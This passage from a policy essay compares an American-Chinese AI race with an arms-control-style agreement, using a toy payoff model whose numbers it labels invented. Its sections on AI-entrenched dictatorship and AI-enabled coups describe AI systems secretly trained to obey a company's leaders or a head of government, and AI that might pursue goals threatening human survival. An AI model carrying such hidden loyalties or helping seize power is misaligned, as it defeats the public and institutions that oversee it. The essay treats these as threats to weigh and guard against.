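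Under an agreement, both countries move more slowly and the risk of catastrophe falls to 10 per cent. The agreement would be worth 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, if China never broke it. A successful betrayal would leave China dominant, so each percentage point of betrayal risk reduces that value by 1 per cent. The agreement is better than racing only if the chance of a successful betrayal is below about 11 per cent. If the democracies had only a 60 per cent chance of leading, racing would be worth 0.48 and the limit would rise to about 33 per cent.

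All these numbers are invented. The table starts from the first case and shows what happens when the inputs change.

| Change | Racing | Agreement, if kept | Highest tolerable chance of betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.72 | 11 per cent |
| Chance of leading is 60 per cent | 0.48 | 0.72 | 33 per cent |
| Chance of leading is 95 per cent | 0.76 | 0.72 | Worse than racing even if kept |
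| A race carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe | 0.48 | 0.72 | 33 per cent |
| An agreement is as risky as a race | 0.64 | 0.64 | None |
| Sharing is worth 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.54 | Worse than racing even if kept |
| Chinese dominance is worth 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 | None |
| Chinese dominance is worth 0.5 and sharing 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 25 per cent |

A milder view of Chinese dominance can weaken the case for an agreement, because a government that minds losing less has less to fear from a race it will probably win. But anyone who finds Chinese dominance tolerable should probably also think better of sharing power with China, and the last row shows that this can more than offset the first effect. If it did not matter at all who led, only catastrophe would count, and the agreement would be better however often China cheated.

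Most positions in this dispute differ on one or two of these inputs. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic think the democracies can build a commanding lead. Aschenbrenner also expects that betrayal would be easy, and the breakout times partly support him. Pottinger and Gallagher think the party would break almost any promise. Scher and colleagues think a race is so likely to end in catastrophe that the other inputs hardly matter, while Goldstein and Salib stress the risk of war and the possibility that neither side is clearly ahead. Ding would rate a Chinese lead well above 0.

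A Chinese government with the opposite preferences would have only a 20 per cent chance of leading in the first case, so racing would be worth 0.16 to it. It ought to sign unless it thought an American betrayal was more than 78 per cent likely. Beijing has shown no eagerness to sign, so some of its estimates or preferences must be very different from those assumed here. For example, it may not be competing for superintelligence at all.

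### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

China's main plan for AI, the AI Plus initiative of August 2025, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It aims to spread AI through the economy, partly to cope with demographic problems, with targets of 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Minval Politika, an Azerbaijani site summarising an article in *Foreign Policy*, says nobody is sure what the percentages measure. The five-year plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would require.

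Party theorists write about AI in similar terms. Writing in *Hongqi Wengao*, a magazine run by the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, Yang Jianlei (2026) called AI a tool of production and denied that people want to create a separate kind of mind. Yang wanted China to stop copying the West by adding ever more chips and electricity, but also wanted it to move from following to leading, and regretted that most core breakthroughs had come from the West.

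Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes the Chinese strategy as "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chips, accept models one or two years behind America's in the meantime, and try to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. The essay infers that Chinese leaders do not really believe in superintelligence, since otherwise such a gap would terrify them. That inference is shaky, because a government short of chips has to plan for being behind, whatever it believes about superintelligence. The small number of Chinese orders for H200s is better evidence that catching up quickly is not Beijing's first priority.

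Some Chinese companies have more ambitious plans than the government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Zhipu hopes its next model will be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

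Their spending is rising fast as well. Transformer compared the roughly $2 billion Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI, but larger Chinese companies have since announced much bigger sums. OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, a South Korean article, reports that ByteDance plans to raise its capital spending to as much as $70 billion and that Tencent's rose by 176 per cent in a year. Much of this may pay for running models rather than training better ones, as daily use of ByteDance's chatbot nearly tripled in the first half of 2026.

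Chinese leaders must by now know of the warnings. On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down. Writing on *Qiushi*'s website in July, Zhong Yan had treated loss of control as a real risk but ruled out refusing to develop AI, and blamed the Hugging Face break-in on America's market-led approach. Hanania, an American commentator, asks why a state so ready to suppress possible harms has not already slowed AI research. Perhaps its leaders expect the economic gains soon and think the danger is distant.

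There is fairly strong evidence that Beijing has no crash programme to build superintelligence, but much weaker evidence about what it would do if it saw one succeed elsewhere. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in the same month that the United States dropped the bomb on Japan. The United States can also overestimate its rivals. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, but it had only a handful.

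Americans may also be underrating their own lead. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* examines several reasons people give for expecting China to overtake the United States. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, which is evidence against the claim that Chinese scientists are going home. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that helps little without advanced chips to use it. People Qian met in Washington wanted a larger lead before slowing down, but none could say how large.

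If China's effort were weaker, the United States would have less reason to hurry. It could use part of its lead to work on safety, as Amodei proposes, and reduce the 20 per cent risk without an agreement with Beijing. The model, in which a weaker Chinese effort makes racing look better by raising the American chance of leading, is therefore misleading on this point.

### How AI could make authoritarian rule permanent

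Many Americans rate Chinese dominance near 0 because they fear it would never end. Dictators have usually been vulnerable to the people around them. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) counts 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 in coups, and popular uprisings removed 32. AI could make a dictatorship permanent only if it protected the ruler from generals and colleagues as well as from popular uprisings.

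China already watches its people closely. Bequelin describes in The Ideas Letter how the authorities divide neighbourhoods into small blocks, which they monitor with cameras, police databases and residents' committees. They combine these records with commercial data to follow people on lists of "target populations". In Xinjiang, where by some estimates the state has detained up to a tenth of the 11 million non-Han people, officials used an algorithm to help decide whom to imprison, indoctrinate or watch. China built all this before the latest AI, when officials still had to do most of the reading and listening themselves, whereas AI could read every message and follow up every suspicion.

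Some evidence suggests that such tools work. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues compared Chinese localities over time and found that police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that places with more of it had less unrest later. But the technology did not prevent the November 2022 protests against covid restrictions, and the government abandoned most of those restrictions within weeks.

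AI could protect a ruler from insiders if it replaced soldiers and police. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Armed robots that worked as intended would not refuse such an order. Dictatorships are also vulnerable when the ruler dies. Lukas Finnveden and colleagues argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI systems could preserve a regime's goals almost indefinitely by keeping many identical copies, correcting errors and checking one another, as long as no outside power interfered.

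These arguments depend on AI that reliably obeys its owner, and on far more robots than any country has today. They also count against some agreements, since a joint laboratory would give the party the best models for entrenching its rule at home. Someone who cares a lot about people in China might therefore rate sharing at 0.6, which is enough in the table to make even a faithfully kept agreement worse than racing. A training limit set well below superintelligence avoids much of this problem because neither government gets the dangerous technology.

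### Whether American leadership would be better

The two countries treat their own citizens very differently today. In the 2025 report from Freedom House, an American organisation, analysts scored countries on political rights and civil liberties, giving the United States 84 points out of 100 and China 9. The scores describe governments that still depend on human officials, and superintelligence might free a leader in either country from that dependence.

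*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI itself. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), explain how this could happen in a democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal to one person, or a company's leaders could secretly train its models to obey them. The remedies they suggest include independent audits for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the best models. American courts and elections make these safeguards easier to adopt, but a government in a hurry to beat China might go ahead before they are in place.

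If the model included a 20 per cent chance that an American victory would end in a takeover worth 0, racing would be worth 0.51 instead of 0.64. An agreement without this risk would then be better as long as the chance of betrayal was below 29 per cent. An agreement might also carry some risk of a takeover, which would lower that limit.

Behaviour towards other countries is harder to compare. Lindsey O'Rourke, in *Covert Regime Change* (2018), counted 64 secret and six open American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War. But the United States did not use its four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb to conquer anyone, and it helped turn West Germany and Japan into democracies. China has not fought a major war since 1979, but it has never had a comparable advantage over the other great powers. Its conduct in Tibet and Hong Kong is evidence of how it treats places it regards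 as its own.

Anyone who values free speech and elections has good reason to prefer American leadership. But if the catastrophe in question is human extinction, rating Chinese dominance at 0 means judging it to be just as bad, and the evidence does not support that. The exact rating above 0 is a matter of judgement, and a Uyghur in Xinjiang might reasonably choose a lower number than a farmer in Brazil.

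### How likely a catastrophe is

Individual estimates of the danger vary widely. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Only about 15 per cent of the people they contacted replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply.

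The Forecasting Research Institute got lower figures in a 2022 tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts, exchanged arguments and revised their answers. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, was 0.38 per cent. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, though this does not show they were wrong about extinction.

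Neither study examined how much the danger would fall if the United States and China reached an agreement, so the model's fall from 20 to 10 per cent is a guess. The size of the fall depends largely on whether competition makes developers less careful.

### Whether competition has weakened safety

Opponents of AI safety rules have repeatedly cited the fear of China. Transformer reports that a campaign website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a 2024 California bill to require safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. His adviser David Sacks defended the decision by pointing to a new DeepSeek model and asking, in effect, why America should accept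 rules that China might not.

American talk of a race can weaken safety efforts in China too. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that America's new AI plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards, because its opening line declared a race for "global dominance".

Competition with China is a poor reason to oppose modest safety rules. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the rules then under discussion would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a model, and that likely later rules would add another 1 per cent. Together they would reduce America's advantage in computing power from roughly 10 times to about 9.8 times, whereas selling China large numbers of advanced chips could reduce it to about twice. The 1 per cent figure comes from informal conversations with people at AI companies, but the conclusion would hold even if the true figure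 were several times higher. A six-month pause would reduce America's lead by much more than these rules would.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is direct evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, though the competitors include other American companies.

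However, developers have sometimes accepted delays while their rivals kept working. Anthropic later delayed training its next model, and Alexandr Wang, now head of Meta's AI laboratory, says Meta held back its Muse model for months over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Wang was praising his own company, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model delayed for safety was also unfinished.

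Competition therefore seems to weaken safety without making caution impossible. Nobody has measured how much of the pressure comes from China, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would still compete for customers and investors if China stopped competing. An agreement between the two governments would make these companies more careful only if the US government also made them slow down.
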